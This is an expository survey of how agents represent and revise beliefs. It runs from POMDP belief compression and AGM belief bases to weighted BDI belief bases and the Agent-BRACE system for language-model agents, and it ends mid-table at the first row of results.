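In *Finding Approximate POMDP Solutions Through Belief Compression*, an early paper on the subject, Roy, Gordon and Thrun (2011) observe that the probability distributions an agent actually encounters often lie close to a surface with few dimensions. Their method learns a few features that describe positions on that surface and plans using only those. It can handle models orders of magnitude larger than conventional methods can.

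A summary that reproduces the distribution closely may still waste memory on differences that never affect a decision. An approximate information state is a summary that lets the agent predict, to within a small error, both its next reward and what the summary itself will be after the next step. The size of those errors limits how much the agent loses by planning with the summary. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) treats such a summary as a way of grouping histories and proves a tighter limit on the loss than the one Subramanian and Mahajan gave in 2019. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves a similar limit without probabilities, for agents that prepare for the worst case. The same idea applies to language-model agents that replace their history with a written summary. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization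 for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models this with a distribution based on the summary alone.

Grouping can also help an agent learn. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that an agent can learn to act almost optimally after every possible history only if it sorts histories into finitely many groups. There are infinitely many histories, and the agent can experience only some of them in finite time.

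Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, prove a lower limit on how much an agent with B bits of memory must lose, however it uses that memory. They look for a "decision witness", a grouping of belief states in which different groups require different actions and choosing the wrong action causes at least a fixed loss. If the agent can't determine the group from its memory and current observation, it will sometimes choose wrongly. The minimum loss depends on how often such situations arise, how much loss a mistake causes and how much uncertainty remains about the group.

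In one of their examples, an agent earns 1 at each step if it correctly names the position of an object moving around a ring of K places. With probability q its sensor reports the position, and otherwise it reports only how far the object has moved since the last step. The agent knows the starting position, so with enough memory it can always be right. With B binary digits, where 2^B divides K, the smallest possible loss is

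γ(1 − q)/(1 − γ) · (1 − 2^B/K),

where γ is the discount factor, the number by which each step's reward shrinks relative to the step before. Suppose there are 16 places, q is 0.2 and γ is 0.9. An agent that is always right earns a discounted total of 10. With three digits of memory it can distinguish only eight positions and must lose at least 7.2 × 0.5 = 3.6. With four digits it loses nothing. The exact distribution at each step would add nothing to those four digits, because the agent is always certain of the position.

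RECAP, a method for building a small memory, stores up to 2^B representative distributions and remembers only which one it is using. When an observation arrives, the agent updates that representative by Bayes' theorem, chooses an action, predicts the result and switches to a suitable representative for the next step. The method selects representatives partly by how much reward the agent would lose by confusing the belief states they stand for. On 11 benchmark problems, it did better than other finite-memory representations with the same memory limit. It requires a known model of the world, which many agents don't have.

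Compression of this kind also ties the memory to a particular set of rewards. An agent built for the original tiger problem can forget any lead beyond two sounds. If the penalty for meeting the tiger rises from 100 to 1,000, the agent must be at least 98.9 percent sure before it opens a door, and a lead of two makes it only 97 percent sure. It needs a lead of three, which its old memory can't record. An agent that had kept the full distribution would only have to work out a new policy.

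## Adding detail to a set of sentences: belief bases and conditional beliefs

Orders, rankings and probability distributions hold more information than a belief set because they give every world a position, rank or probability. But people express beliefs in sentences, and databases store them that way, so researchers have also looked for ways to add information to a set of sentences. One way is to leave the set unclosed under logical consequence, keeping only the sentences that the agent believes in their own right. Another is to keep the set closed but enrich the language with sentences about what the agent would believe if it learned something, or about what it believes now.

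### Two bases, one belief set

A belief base is a set of sentences, not closed under consequence, from which the agent's other beliefs follow. Sven Ove Hansson, who has done much to develop the theory of bases, gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Let p be "the Liberal Party will support the steel subsidy" and q be "Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it". Abe's base is {p, q}. Bob's is {p, p ↔ q}, where p ↔ q means "p if and only if q". He might expect Smith to follow her party. Both men have the belief set Cn(p ∧ q). Then both learn that p is false:

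| | Abe | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Base at the start | p, q | p, p ↔ q |
| After withdrawing p | q | p ↔ q |
| After adding ¬p | ¬p, q | ¬p, p ↔ q |
| Smith's vote, in his opinion | for | not for |

To withdraw p, an agent looks for the largest subsets of its base that do not imply p. If there are several, it selects the best ones and keeps only the sentences they share. Abe's base has only one such subset, {q}, and Bob's has only {p ↔ q}, so neither man has to choose. The belief set Cn(p ∧ q) has two such subsets, one containing q and the other p ↔ q, and nothing in the set determines which is better.

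A base therefore supplies part of a plausibility order. When p turns out to be false, Abe falls back on the world in which Smith votes for the subsidy, because that world makes one sentence in his base true and the alternative makes none. Bob's base favors the alternative. Neither base gives a complete order; Abe's, for example, does not rank the world where only p is true against the world where only q is true. If we ignore tautologies and rewordings, 109 bases have the closure Cn(p ∧ q), compared with 13 plausibility orders.

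Hansson argues for bases on the ground that logical closure fills a belief set with merely derived sentences, which aren't worth keeping once their support is gone. Someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is also committed to "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*". AGM allows her to keep the second sentence when she learns that Shakespeare did not write the play, and she would then conclude that Dickens did. If her base contains only the sentence about Shakespeare, she gives up the "or" sentence when she gives up that one.

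Belief bases can also distinguish one inconsistent state from another. Suppose a database has received conflicting reports about p and a single report of q, so its base is {p, ¬p, q}. The closure contains every sentence, as it does for any inconsistent base. But the base has two largest consistent subsets, {p, q} and {¬p, q}, and both contain q, so the database can remove the conflict and keep q. An agent with a base can therefore add a report first and decide afterwards whether to give up the report or its old beliefs. An agent with only a belief set can't do this, because adding a contradictory report turns the belief set into the set of all sentences, whatever the agent believed before.

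### Recording the reasons

Reason maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle pioneered in the late 1970s under the name "truth maintenance", also record how a program reached each conclusion. One component of the program draws inferences and passes the justification for each to the maintenance system. When the program withdraws an assumption, the system withdraws every conclusion that has no other justification.

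*Belief Revision: An Introduction* (Gärdenfors, 1992) describes a database with four entries: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, it comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. The program infers that the bird is white, but the bird turns out to be black. A stored justification links the inference to the four entries, so the program doesn't have to search the rest of the database for the error, but it still has to choose which of the four to give up.

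A plain base would leave the same choice, since the program could repeat the deduction. Stored justifications add more when the reasons for a belief don't prove it. In Doyle's system, a justification can list beliefs that must be absent as well as beliefs that must be present. In Pollock and Gillies's case of the red lamps, the belief that the object is red can depend on there being no sign of red lighting, so the program withdraws that belief when it receives information about the lamps.

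Gärdenfors distinguishes "foundations" theories, which keep track of the justifications for beliefs, from "coherence" theories, in which only how well the beliefs fit together matters. He associates belief sets with coherence theories and sees traces of foundations theories in belief bases. Hansson objects that closure under logical consequence is a poor model of coherence. Someone may believe "Paris or Rome is the capital of France" only because she believes that Paris is the capital, and hardly any coherentist would say that the first belief supports the second.

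In 1984 Hector Levesque drew a related distinction between explicit beliefs, which an agent actively holds, and implicit beliefs, which are everything that would be true if the explicit ones were. In his logic, explicit beliefs are closed only under a weaker consequence relation that tolerates contradictions. Abe and Bob have the same implicit beliefs, but their explicit beliefs differ. Abe explicitly believes p ↔ q, because it follows from p and q even in the weaker logic. Bob does not explicitly believe q, because in that logic q does not follow from p and p ↔ q.

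Explicit belief differs from membership in a base. Levesque's distinction concerns what an agent has worked out, while a base records what the agent would keep independently of its other beliefs. A mathematician may explicitly believe a theorem that she would drop at once if she found a mistake in the proof, so the theorem would not belong in her base.

### Giving up a belief and regaining it

The AGM postulate of Recovery is a test of whether closure matters. K ÷ p is the belief set that remains after an agent withdraws p from K. Recovery requires K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, so an agent that withdraws a belief and then adds it back must regain everything it lost. Chopra, Ghose and Meyer, in *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery*, give an everyday example that fits Recovery. Someone believes he has enough money for the movies, realizes he left his wallet at home, and then finds a twenty in his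 pocket.

The standard AGM method of contraction satisfies Recovery because closed sets contain so many derived sentences. The sentence p → r is false only when p is true and r is false.

1. Suppose the agent believes p and r. Its belief set K also contains p → r, which follows from r.
2. Let X be one of the largest subsets of K that do not imply p. If X lacked p → r, adding it would have to yield p, so X would imply (p → r) → p.
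3. That sentence is logically equivalent to p. If p is false, p → r is true, and the whole sentence is false. X would therefore imply p, which it does not. So X must contain p → r.
4. This holds for every such X, so p → r is in K ÷ p. When the agent adds p again, r comes back.

Regaining a belief should not always restore the other beliefs that were lost with it. In a well-known example from Hansson, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells her that the book is a novel, so she stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later, a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Under Recovery, she must again believe in both the son and the daughter, because her belief set kept "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son" and the same conditional about a daughter. If she has the base {son, daughter}, she drops both sentences when she gives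 up "Cleopatra had a child", and later regains only the belief that Cleopatra had a child.

In a second example, someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal, but then gives up the belief that he is a criminal. If they then learn that George is a shoplifter, they believe again that he is a criminal, so under Recovery they also go back to believing that he is a mass murderer.

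Such results are hard to avoid while belief sets stay closed. For closed sets, Recovery follows even from Core-retainment, a weaker-looking postulate that requires only that every belief the agent loses helped in some way to imply the one it withdrew. Severe withdrawal does not satisfy Recovery, but it connects unrelated beliefs. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, there is at least one of these beliefs that she can't withdraw without losing the other. Hansson regards it as an open problem to find a plausible contraction for belief sets that does not satisfy Recovery.

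Chopra and colleagues defend Recovery for information that comes from a single source. In their version of the Cleopatra example, the reader hears that Cleopatra had no children and then that she did. If the same person makes both statements, the second cancels the only reason for giving up the reader's earlier beliefs, so the reader should return to them. If a different person makes the second statement, the reader still has the original reason to give them up.

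This reply works for their version, but not for Hansson's, in which the friend discredits the book. If that friend later adds that Cleopatra did have a child, the book is still a novel. The important question is whether the reader regains her reason for believing in the son and daughter, which a reason maintenance system could record but a belief set cannot.

The dispute over Recovery makes no difference to a single revision. Gärdenfors reports a theorem by Hans Rott that two ways of contracting a belief set, one that satisfies Recovery and one that does not, lead to exactly the same revisions. To revise by ¬p, the agent withdraws p and adds ¬p, and ¬p entails every sentence of the form p → r, whether or not the contraction kept it. Recovery matters only when an agent gives up a belief without accepting its negation.

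A similar question arises with repeated revision. Under postulate C2, a report that contradicts the previous one cancels it completely, which Chopra and colleagues consider too strong. They propose a weaker condition for reports from one source. If an agent that does not believe α learns α and then ¬α, it must end up with all its original beliefs.

### The price of wording

Two bases can have the same consequences but behave differently because they divide the information into different sentences. If Abe stored p ∧ q as one sentence, withdrawing p would remove the whole sentence, and he would also lose his belief about Smith's vote. Delgrande and Jin's example of the party guests has the same problem.

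Redundant sentences can also affect what an agent keeps when it withdraws a belief. Adding p ∨ q to {p, q} doesn't change what the base implies. But suppose the agent has to withdraw p ∧ q and has no reason to prefer either p or q. It then keeps only the sentences shared by all the largest subsets of its base that don't imply p ∧ q. For {p, q}, those subsets are {p} and {q}, so it keeps nothing. For {p, q, p ∨ q}, they are {p, p ∨ q} and {q, p ∨ q}, so it keeps p ∨ q.

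Sensitivity to wording is useful if the sentences reflect how the information arrived or what depends on what, but a nuisance if they reflect only a programmer's choice of file format. Two databases with the same content could then give different answers after the same correction. AGM's Extensionality postulate prevents the wording of the new information from making such a difference. Gärdenfors has argued that a belief set with an entrenchment ordering can provide much of the computational advantage of a base. A designer can also order a base by giving each sentence a weight.

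### Flocks of bases

Bochman, in *Two Representations for Iterative Non-prioritized Change*, argues that AGM and base contraction both lose information when an agent changes its mind more than once. He adapts an example of Hansson's. Two equally reliable friends tell a student about the city of Niamey. One says that it is in Nigeria (A), the other that it has a university (B). The student then has to give up the belief that Niamey is a university town in Nigeria, but has no reason to trust one friend more than the other. (Niamey is in fact the capital of Niger, and it does have a university.)

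Since at least one friend may well be right, the student should still believe A ∨ B. Suppose she then discovers that the first friend was guessing, and withdraws A. She no longer has a reason to doubt the second friend, so she should believe B:

| | Base | AGM belief set | Flock |
|---|---|---|---|
| After both reports | {A, B} | Cn(A ∧ B) | {{A, B}} |
| After withdrawing A ∧ B | empty | Cn(A ∨ B) | {{A}, {B}} |
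| After also withdrawing A | empty | Cn(A ∨ B) | {{B}} |

The first withdrawal empties the base, because {A} and {B} have no sentence in common. The AGM agent keeps A ∨ B but forgets that it had separate support for A and for B. By the second withdrawal, the agent no longer believes A, so its beliefs do not change.

Bochman describes the second step as evidence that rules out A. If this means that the student learns ¬A, the AGM agent gets the right result, because it can infer B from A ∨ B and ¬A. It gets the wrong result only if the student withdraws A without accepting ¬A. The agent with the empty base gets the wrong result in both cases.

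Bochman solves this by keeping all the alternatives. A flock is a set of bases. The agent ignores any base contained in another and believes a sentence if every remaining base implies it. To withdraw a sentence, the agent replaces each base with its largest subsets that do not imply the sentence. Withdrawing A from the flock {{A}, {B}} gives an empty base and {B}. The empty base is contained in {B}, so the agent ignores it, and the student believes B. Ronald Fagin and colleagues introduced flocks in 1986, but in their version the smaller base counts, so the student would believe nothing. In Bochman's version, the order of withdrawals never matters.

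Flocks are even more sensitive to wording than single bases. Suppose that after the first withdrawal, the student hears from a third person that Niamey has a university. Adding B to each base gives {{A, B}, {B}}. The second base is contained in the first, so the student would also believe that Niamey is in Nigeria, which the new report does not support. To prevent this, Bochman adds the report as a new sentence B′, equivalent to B but written differently. The result, {{A, B′}, {B, B′}}, supports B without A. If the student later withdraws B, she is left with {{A}}, which preserves what the first friend said.

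A flock can also become very large. Suppose a base contains 20 pairs of sentences and, for each pair, the agent learns that it can't keep both. Each withdrawal doubles the number of bases, so the flock ends up with 2^20 bases, which is more than a million.

### Putting conditionals into the belief set

A belief set over a richer language could hold the missing information without any of this bookkeeping. In a footnote of 1929, Frank Ramsey suggested that two people who argue about "if p, will q?" add p hypothetically to what they know and then argue about q. The modern Ramsey test turns this into a rule. Write A > B for the conditional belief "if I learned A, I would believe B". Then

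A > B ∈ K if and only if B ∈ K ∗ A.

This conditional differs from A → B, which is true whenever A is false. The robots with orders A and B both believe that the lamp is on and the door is shut. Both therefore believe "not both → the lamp is off", just because they believe "not both" is false. Only the robot with order B has the conditional belief "not both > the lamp is off".

With conditionals in the language, the two robots have different belief sets. The 13 orders that gave the belief set Cn(p ∧ q) now give 13 different belief sets, because an agent's responses to single reports determine its order. Friedman and Halpern note that conditionals can indirectly express how strongly an agent holds its beliefs.

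Conditionals can also be nested. By the Ramsey test, A > (B > C) is in the belief set exactly when the agent would believe C after learning A and then B. A belief set with all such sentences would record how the agent would respond to every finite series of reports. Two belief states could then share a belief set only if they were strongly equivalent, so Bel would lose nothing of importance.

### Gärdenfors's triviality theorem

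In 1986 Gärdenfors proved that this can't work if revision also satisfies the AGM postulates. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and let a, b and c stand for the three possibilities. Cara and Dan start with the same belief set K, which leaves all three open. The conflict arises in four steps:

1. Cara learns a ∨ b, and Dan learns a ∨ c. Each report is compatible with K, so by Inclusion and Vacuity Cara's belief set becomes K + (a ∨ b) and Dan's becomes K + (a ∨ c).
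2. If Cara now learned b ∨ c, Vacuity would make her keep a ∨ b, and she would conclude b. By the Ramsey test, she therefore already believes (b ∨ c) > b. Dan believes (b ∨ c) > c for the same reason.
3. Instead, both learn a. This is compatible with everything they believe, so they keep all their beliefs, including the conditionals. Since a implies both a ∨ b and a ∨ c, they now have the same belief set, K + a, and it contains both conditionals.
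4. By the Ramsey test, anyone with this belief set who learned b ∨ c would believe both b and c. But the ball can't be under two cups, so a perfectly possible report would produce contradictory beliefs. This violates Consistency.

The only exceptions are the trivial cases, in which no belief set ever leaves three mutually exclusive possibilities open.

Gärdenfors states the theorem in terms of monotonicity, a consequence of the Ramsey test. Monotonicity requires that if one agent believes everything another believes, this remains true after both learn the same thing. Ordinary AGM agents violate it. Suppose an object is under exactly one of three cups, and let a, b and c be the three possibilities. An agent who believes only a ∨ b concludes b on learning b ∨ c. An agent who believes a also believes a ∨ b, but on learning b ∨ c may well not know which of b and c is true.

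Step 1 of the argument looks suspicious. Inclusion allows Cara to adopt only what follows from K and the report, but she also gains the conditional (b ∨ c) > b, which is a fact about her own dispositions. Under Inclusion, this conditional would have to follow logically from K and a ∨ b, and therefore also from K and a. Someone who started with K and learned only that the ball was under cup a would then have to regard cup b as the next best guess, despite having no reason to prefer it to cup c.

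In 1985, Vann McGee described a real case with the same structure. Before the 1980 American presidential election, polls showed the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with a second Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People had good reason to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican other than Reagan won, it would be Anderson. But they had no reason to believe that if Reagan lost, Anderson would win.

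The theorem can be seen as another form of the two-robot problem. Cara and Dan should end up with the same beliefs about the ball but different conditional beliefs, because Cara has heard a report that favors b over c and Dan has heard one that favors c over b. If K + a is a single belief set, it cannot represent that difference.

### Ways out

Some responses change the Ramsey test or what it applies to. According to Hansson, Rott responded in 1986 by rejecting the test. Levi kept it as a standard for accepting conditionals but denied that the accepted conditionals belong in the belief set. Levi's response removes the contradiction, but we can then no longer hope to recover the whole belief state from the belief set, because the conditionals are not in it.

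Charles Cross and Richmond Thomason instead let agents revise their beliefs only by a basic fact or its negation, never by an "or" sentence such as b ∨ c. The agents reason in a logic with four truth values. The Ramsey test then causes no contradiction, but the agents can't process many ordinary reports.

Michael Morreau replaces revision with updating, the operation for news about a changing world. Suppose an agent knows that either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both. If it learns that the book was there all along, it should conclude that the magazine is not. If it learns instead that a robot has just put the book there, it should draw no conclusion about the magazine. Updating therefore violates Vacuity. It takes each world the agent considers possible and moves to the nearest worlds that fit the news. If Cara hears that someone has made sure the ball isn't under cup a, she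 must allow that it may have moved from a to c, so she no longer concludes that it is under b.

Updating satisfies monotonicity, because an agent that starts with fewer possible worlds never ends up with more. But the conditionals now describe what would happen if someone moved the ball, so an agent's response to learning where the ball has been all along still needs a separate representation.

Friedman and Halpern blame the AGM postulates, specifically the rule that an agent's belief set stays the same when it learns something it already believes. This rule is narrower than Vacuity and follows from Vacuity and Inclusion together. Rott once called it "beyond controversy". But when the robot with order B looked at the lamp and saw what it already believed, its conditional belief about "not both" reversed. If the belief set contains conditionals, it must change in such a case, so Friedman and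 Halpern are not surprised that the rule leads to results like Gärdenfors's.

Beliefs about one's own ignorance also count against Vacuity in general. Suppose a robot has no opinion about the lamp and believes "I do not believe that the lamp is on". It then learns that the lamp is on. This is compatible with its old beliefs, so Vacuity requires it to keep all of them, including the now false belief about its own ignorance. If that belief is dated, the robot can go on believing that it had no opinion at noon. But it should also come to believe that it has one now, which violates Inclusion because this new belief doesn't follow from its old beliefs and the state of the lamp.

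Contraction has a similar problem. Suppose a hotel guest believes that the man in the next room is completely deaf. If she gives up this belief, she gains the conditional belief that practicing the trumpet at night would keep him awake. Contraction has then added a belief to her belief set, although AGM requires that it only remove beliefs.

Friedman and Halpern's objection seems correct. The postulates that protect old beliefs are plausible for facts about a room that stays the same, but an agent's own state changes whenever it learns something. One can apply the postulates only to the factual part of a belief set and read the conditionals off a belief state such as a plausibility order. The Ramsey test then holds without contradiction, but the information about how the agent would revise its beliefs comes from the belief state, not from the enriched belief set as intended. According to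 Hansson, no AGM-style operation has won general acceptance as an adequate treatment of conditionals.

### Beliefs about other agents

In standard AGM, the statement that an agent believes p is about the belief set and cannot be a member of it. Krister Segerberg's dynamic doxastic logic adds such statements to the language, writing Bp for "the agent believes p", so that an agent can have beliefs about its own beliefs. With several agents, the language must also include sentences such as "Ann believes that Bo believes that the lamp is on".

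The usual way to represent such beliefs is a Kripke structure, a set of worlds joined by arrows, with separate arrows for each agent. Ann's arrows from a world lead to the worlds she considers possible there, and she believes whatever is true in all of them. Bo's arrows from those worlds, which may differ from Ann's, represent what she thinks he believes.

Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, mark one world as actual in a structure of worlds and arrows, and define the belief set as all the sentences that are true in that world. This set covers the facts and every agent's beliefs, including beliefs about other agents. Each structure determines one belief set, but different structures can yield the same one. The difference between them is often harmless, for example when one just contains duplicate worlds. But Thielscher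 and Son note that even structures whose worlds and arrows do not match in this way yield the same belief set if the same sentences are true in their actual worlds.

A theorem of Matthew Hennessy and Robin Milner shows that this can happen only if some world has infinitely many arrows leading out of it for a single agent. As with the lamp that stays on forever, information is lost because every sentence is finite. For the finite structures that planning programs use, the belief set determines the structure, except for duplicate worlds and worlds that can't be reached from the actual one by following arrows.

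A list of what each agent believes about the facts loses far more. Suppose Ann has no opinion about the lamp and Bo believes it is on. In one structure Ann thinks Bo has an opinion, and in another she thinks he has none. Their beliefs about the lamp are the same in both, but Ann has a reason to ask him only in the first.

These belief sets also create a technical problem for AGM. For every sentence and every agent, each set contains either the statement that the agent believes the sentence or the statement that it does not. No such set can be a proper subset of another, because the larger one would have to contain a contradiction. Inclusion and Vacuity depend on whether one belief set contains another, so they would be useless as they stand. Thielscher and Son therefore compare only what each agent believes about the facts. Their versions of the two postulates do not restrict how beliefs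 about beliefs change, which fits Friedman and Halpern's diagnosis.

If Ann privately learns something compatible with her beliefs, the new structure needs one copy of the old worlds for her changed view, another for Bo's unchanged view, and a new actual world. Each such update turns n worlds into 2n + 1, so ten updates turn four worlds into 5,119, though a program may be able to merge many of them.

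News that contradicts Ann's beliefs is harder to handle. If she believes that the lamp is on, all her arrows lead to worlds in which it is on, and the structure does not record which other worlds she finds most plausible. In this case, the simplest operator that Thielscher and Son consider replaces the structure with one in which everyone believes only tautologies, then adds the news. Bo therefore loses his belief that the lamp is on because Ann has learned that it is off. He also comes to believe that Ann does not believe it is off, which is false. The operator satisfies all of Thielscher and Son's versions of the AGM postulates but violates their versions of C2 and Independence, and they consider it too drastic for practical use.

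Their second operator changes the worlds that Ann considers possible just enough to make the news true in them. If she believed that the lamp was on and the door was shut, and then learns that the lamp is off, she still believes that the door is shut. Any connection between facts must be encoded as a rule that holds in every world of the structure. After learning that the party would not support the subsidy, Abe and Bob would both still expect Smith to vote for it, unless a rule linked her vote to the party's position, in which case both would change their minds.

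## Belief states in software agents and language models

Programmers have usually stored an agent's beliefs as a plain list of facts. Many of these agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of people as planners. The program keeps separate records of what the agent takes to be true, what it wants and what it has decided to do. In AgentSpeak, a programming language for BDI agents, the beliefs are a set of basic facts. Jason, an implementation of AgentSpeak, also stores negated facts. The related language CAN allows the beliefs to be any set of sentences from which the agent can draw conclusions.

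A CAN agent has a library of plans, each with a triggering event, a condition and a series of steps. For example, when a visitor arrives, the agent might have a plan to open the door if it is shut. The agent uses a plan only if the condition follows from its beliefs. The programmer can add or delete a belief, but can't make it weaker or stronger. If an unreliable sensor reports that the door is shut, the agent must either accept the report as a fact or ignore it.

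### Sentences with weights

In *Managing Different Sources of Uncertainty in a BDI Framework*, Bauters, McAreavey and colleagues extend CAN to CAN+, which replaces the list with a weighted belief base, a set of pairs (ψ, m) where ψ is a sentence and m is a whole number. At most one sentence in the base is true in any given world. The world gets that sentence's number, or 0 if none of the sentences is true in it. Higher numbers mean more plausible worlds, the reverse of ranking functions.

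Reports have weights too. To revise by φ with weight m, the agent adds m to every world in which φ is true. It can do this without listing the worlds:

- It splits each stored sentence ψ that is compatible with φ. If ψ had weight n, then ψ ∧ φ gets n + m and ψ ∧ ¬φ keeps n.
- It leaves the other stored sentences alone.
- If φ is also true in worlds that no stored sentence covers, it adds a sentence for those worlds with weight m.

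Suppose the robot starts with an empty base and learns that the lamp is on (p), with weight 3. Its base is now {(p, 3)}. It then learns that the door is shut (q), with weight 2. It replaces (p, 3) with (p ∧ q, 5) and (p ∧ ¬q, 3), and adds (¬p ∧ q, 2).

| World | After the first report | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| on-shut | 3 | 5 |
| on-open | 3 | 3 |
| off-shut | 0 | 2 |
| off-open | 0 | 0 |

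The weight of a sentence is the highest number assigned to any world in which the sentence is true, and the agent believes a sentence if its weight is higher than that of its negation. Here p has weight 5 and ¬p has weight 2, so the robot believes that the lamp is on. It also believes that the door is shut, which has weight 5, while the negation has weight 3. As with a plausibility order, the agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds.

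The robot now has order A. If the weights had been 2 for the first report and 3 for the second, it would have order B. The sequence of the reports makes no difference here, whereas under lexicographic revision it determined which order the robot had. A CAN+ plan can distinguish the two orders because its condition can compare how firmly the agent holds two beliefs. For example, the robot could have a plan to check the door when it is surer about the lamp than about the door. It would use this plan if it had order A, but not if it had order B.

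Adding weights violates the AGM postulate of Success, since an agent need not believe a weak report. If the robot above receives a report with weight 1 that the lamp is off, off-shut rises only to 3 and the robot still believes that the lamp is on. It takes three such reports to produce a tie and a fourth to make the robot believe that the lamp is off. Bauters and colleagues keep the old command for adding a belief by giving the new belief the highest weight in the agent's current state. This doesn't always make the agent accept the belief, although they say it does. If the robot adds "the lamp is off and the door is open" in this way, off-open rises from 0 to 5 and only ties with on-shut.

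### What the cheaper versions drop

Each revision can double the number of stored sentences and add one more, so twenty reports about unrelated facts can produce 2^20 − 1 sentences. Finding the weight of a sentence is also NP-complete in general. Bauters and colleagues therefore offer a compact version that accepts only reports about single facts. It stores two weights for each fact, one for and one against, and each report adds to one of them. A world's number is the sum of the weights of everything true in it, so weights of 3 for the lamp being on and 2 for the door being shut give the same numbers as the table.

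Like the planner's list of known facts, this version can't record links between facts, such as that exactly one of p and q is true. It does record how strongly the evidence favors each fact. Only the difference between the two weights affects which worlds rank highest, so an agent with weights of 5 for the lamp being on and 4 against will respond to every later report as if the weights were 1 and 0.

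CAN+ also lets a programmer store groups of facts separately, for example using probabilities for one group and weights for another. This saves space, but the agent can fail to learn from information that connects the groups. Suppose the lamp and the door are in different groups, and the robot learns that the lamp is on if and only if the door is shut. The rule for splitting a report between groups adds the same weight to "the lamp is on" and "the lamp is off", and likewise for the door, so the robot's beliefs don't change. If it later sees that the door is open, it can't infer that the lamp is off.

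### Undoing a revision

Because revision adds weights, a CAN+ agent can cancel the report (q, 2) by revising with (q, −2). *An Algebraic Structuring of Epistemic States for BDI Agents in Uncertain Environments* (Costa, Souza and Ralha, 2026) extends this from single reports to whole bases. Its operator revises one weighted base by another, adding the weights wherever sentences from the two bases can be true together. To undo this, the agent revises again by the same base with the sign of every weight reversed. If we treat two bases as equal when each world gets the same number from both, the bases form an abelian group, so the order of revisions doesn't matter, the empty base changes nothing, and every base has an inverse.

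An agent can therefore withdraw an early report and keep everything it has learned since. If the robot finds out that its lamp sensor was broken, it subtracts (p, 3) and still believes that the door is shut. It needs a separate record of the sensor's reports and their weights, because the base contains only the totals. The method also excludes infinite weights, so an agent can't use it to withdraw something it treats as certain, because no finite number cancels an infinite weight.

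Costa and colleagues plan backwards from a goal by inverting the changes that actions make to an agent's beliefs. In one of their worked examples, a vacuum-cleaning robot moves among three squares. Traveling from square 2 to square 3 subtracts 1 from the weight of being on square 2 and adds 1 to the weight of being on square 3. To work out what the robot must believe before the trip, the planner reverses these changes and adds the conditions for making the trip. The paper leaves for later study how much computation this backward step takes.

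Few learned agents revise beliefs this explicitly. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys 98 papers on such agents, of which 46 deal with representing beliefs and only 7 with revising them. Most of the seven turn sensor readings into beliefs without considering what to do when beliefs conflict. About half of the 98 papers use language models. Some agents keep their beliefs as text. Reflexion, for example, stores written feedback on its earlier attempts. In other agents, the beliefs are implicit in the parameters of a trained model, where a programmer can't look them up or delete them.

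Part of the reason may lie in the theory. Almeida and Casals (2026) point out in *From Doyle to AGM* that AGM revision is intractable in the worst case. It also needs an ordering of beliefs, and the theory gives little guidance on how to get one from users or data. They think research on belief bases is now mature enough for researchers to start building revision into real agents.

### Why a summary acts as a belief set

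A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. To make it an agent, a programmer gives it a goal and a description of its situation, and has it write an action. The simplest memory is a transcript of everything so far, but the transcript keeps growing, so many systems have the model write a short summary after each step and discard the rest.

Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent-BRACE* that such a summary reduces a probability distribution to a single best guess. "The key is in the kitchen" reads the same whether the agent saw the key there or inferred it from the layout of the house. Suppose two agents have this summary, the first from seeing the key and the second from inference, and neither finds the key on the kitchen table. The first should keep searching the kitchen, and the second should consider other rooms. But if both run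 the same model on the same summary, they will do the same thing, apart from random variation in the output. Friedman and Halpern make the same objection to revising belief sets by a fixed rule.

A summary could include words for uncertainty, but Agent-BRACE requires them. It replaces the summary with a list of short claims about the situation, each labeled confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. One language model, the belief model, takes the goal, the previous list and the latest observation, and writes a new list. A second, the policy model, takes the goal, the new list and the observation, and chooses an action. Neither model receives the full history. The list is a belief state in the sense used here because, together with the two trained models, it determines how the agent will respond to whatever it observes next.

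### How Agent-BRACE learns

Singh and colleagues built two versions of the system, one from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and one from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, small language models with about 3 and 4 billion parameters. In each version, the belief model and the policy model start as copies of the same base model. The belief model first learns the format by imitating lists written by a larger model, GPT 5.4 mini. The belief and policy models then both improve by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its parameters to earn more reward.

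The policy model earns 1 for completing the task and 0 for failing. The belief model's reward is the average of four scores, and it falls to zero if the list breaks the format:

- Tracking multiplies the share of new facts that the model added by the share of claims that the observation has not made out of date. If the model records three of four new facts and leaves two contradicted claims in a list of twenty, it scores 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675.
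- Correctness compares the claims and labels with the true state of the game, giving half credit for a true claim with the wrong label.
- Diversity is higher when the model uses all seven labels evenly.
- Success rewards the belief model if the agent completes the task, with a discount for later steps.

A larger language model scores tracking and correctness. The tracking score trains the belief model to do something like revision, since the model has to accept new information and drop beliefs that contradict it. But the score provides no rule for which belief to drop when two beliefs are each compatible with the new information and conflict with it only when taken together.

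The agents play text adventure games generated by a program called TextWorld. In Quest, the agent explores rooms, opens doors and containers, and collects a target object. In Treasure, it searches a maze for a named object. In Cooking, it finds a recipe, gathers ingredients and prepares the meal. Agent-BRACE and the trained baselines learned only from easy Quest games of up to 15 steps. The tests used 200 harder games of each type, with up to 100 steps.

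| Method | 3B model, average | 4B model, average | 4B model, Cooking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 4.7 | 65.3 | 69.5 |
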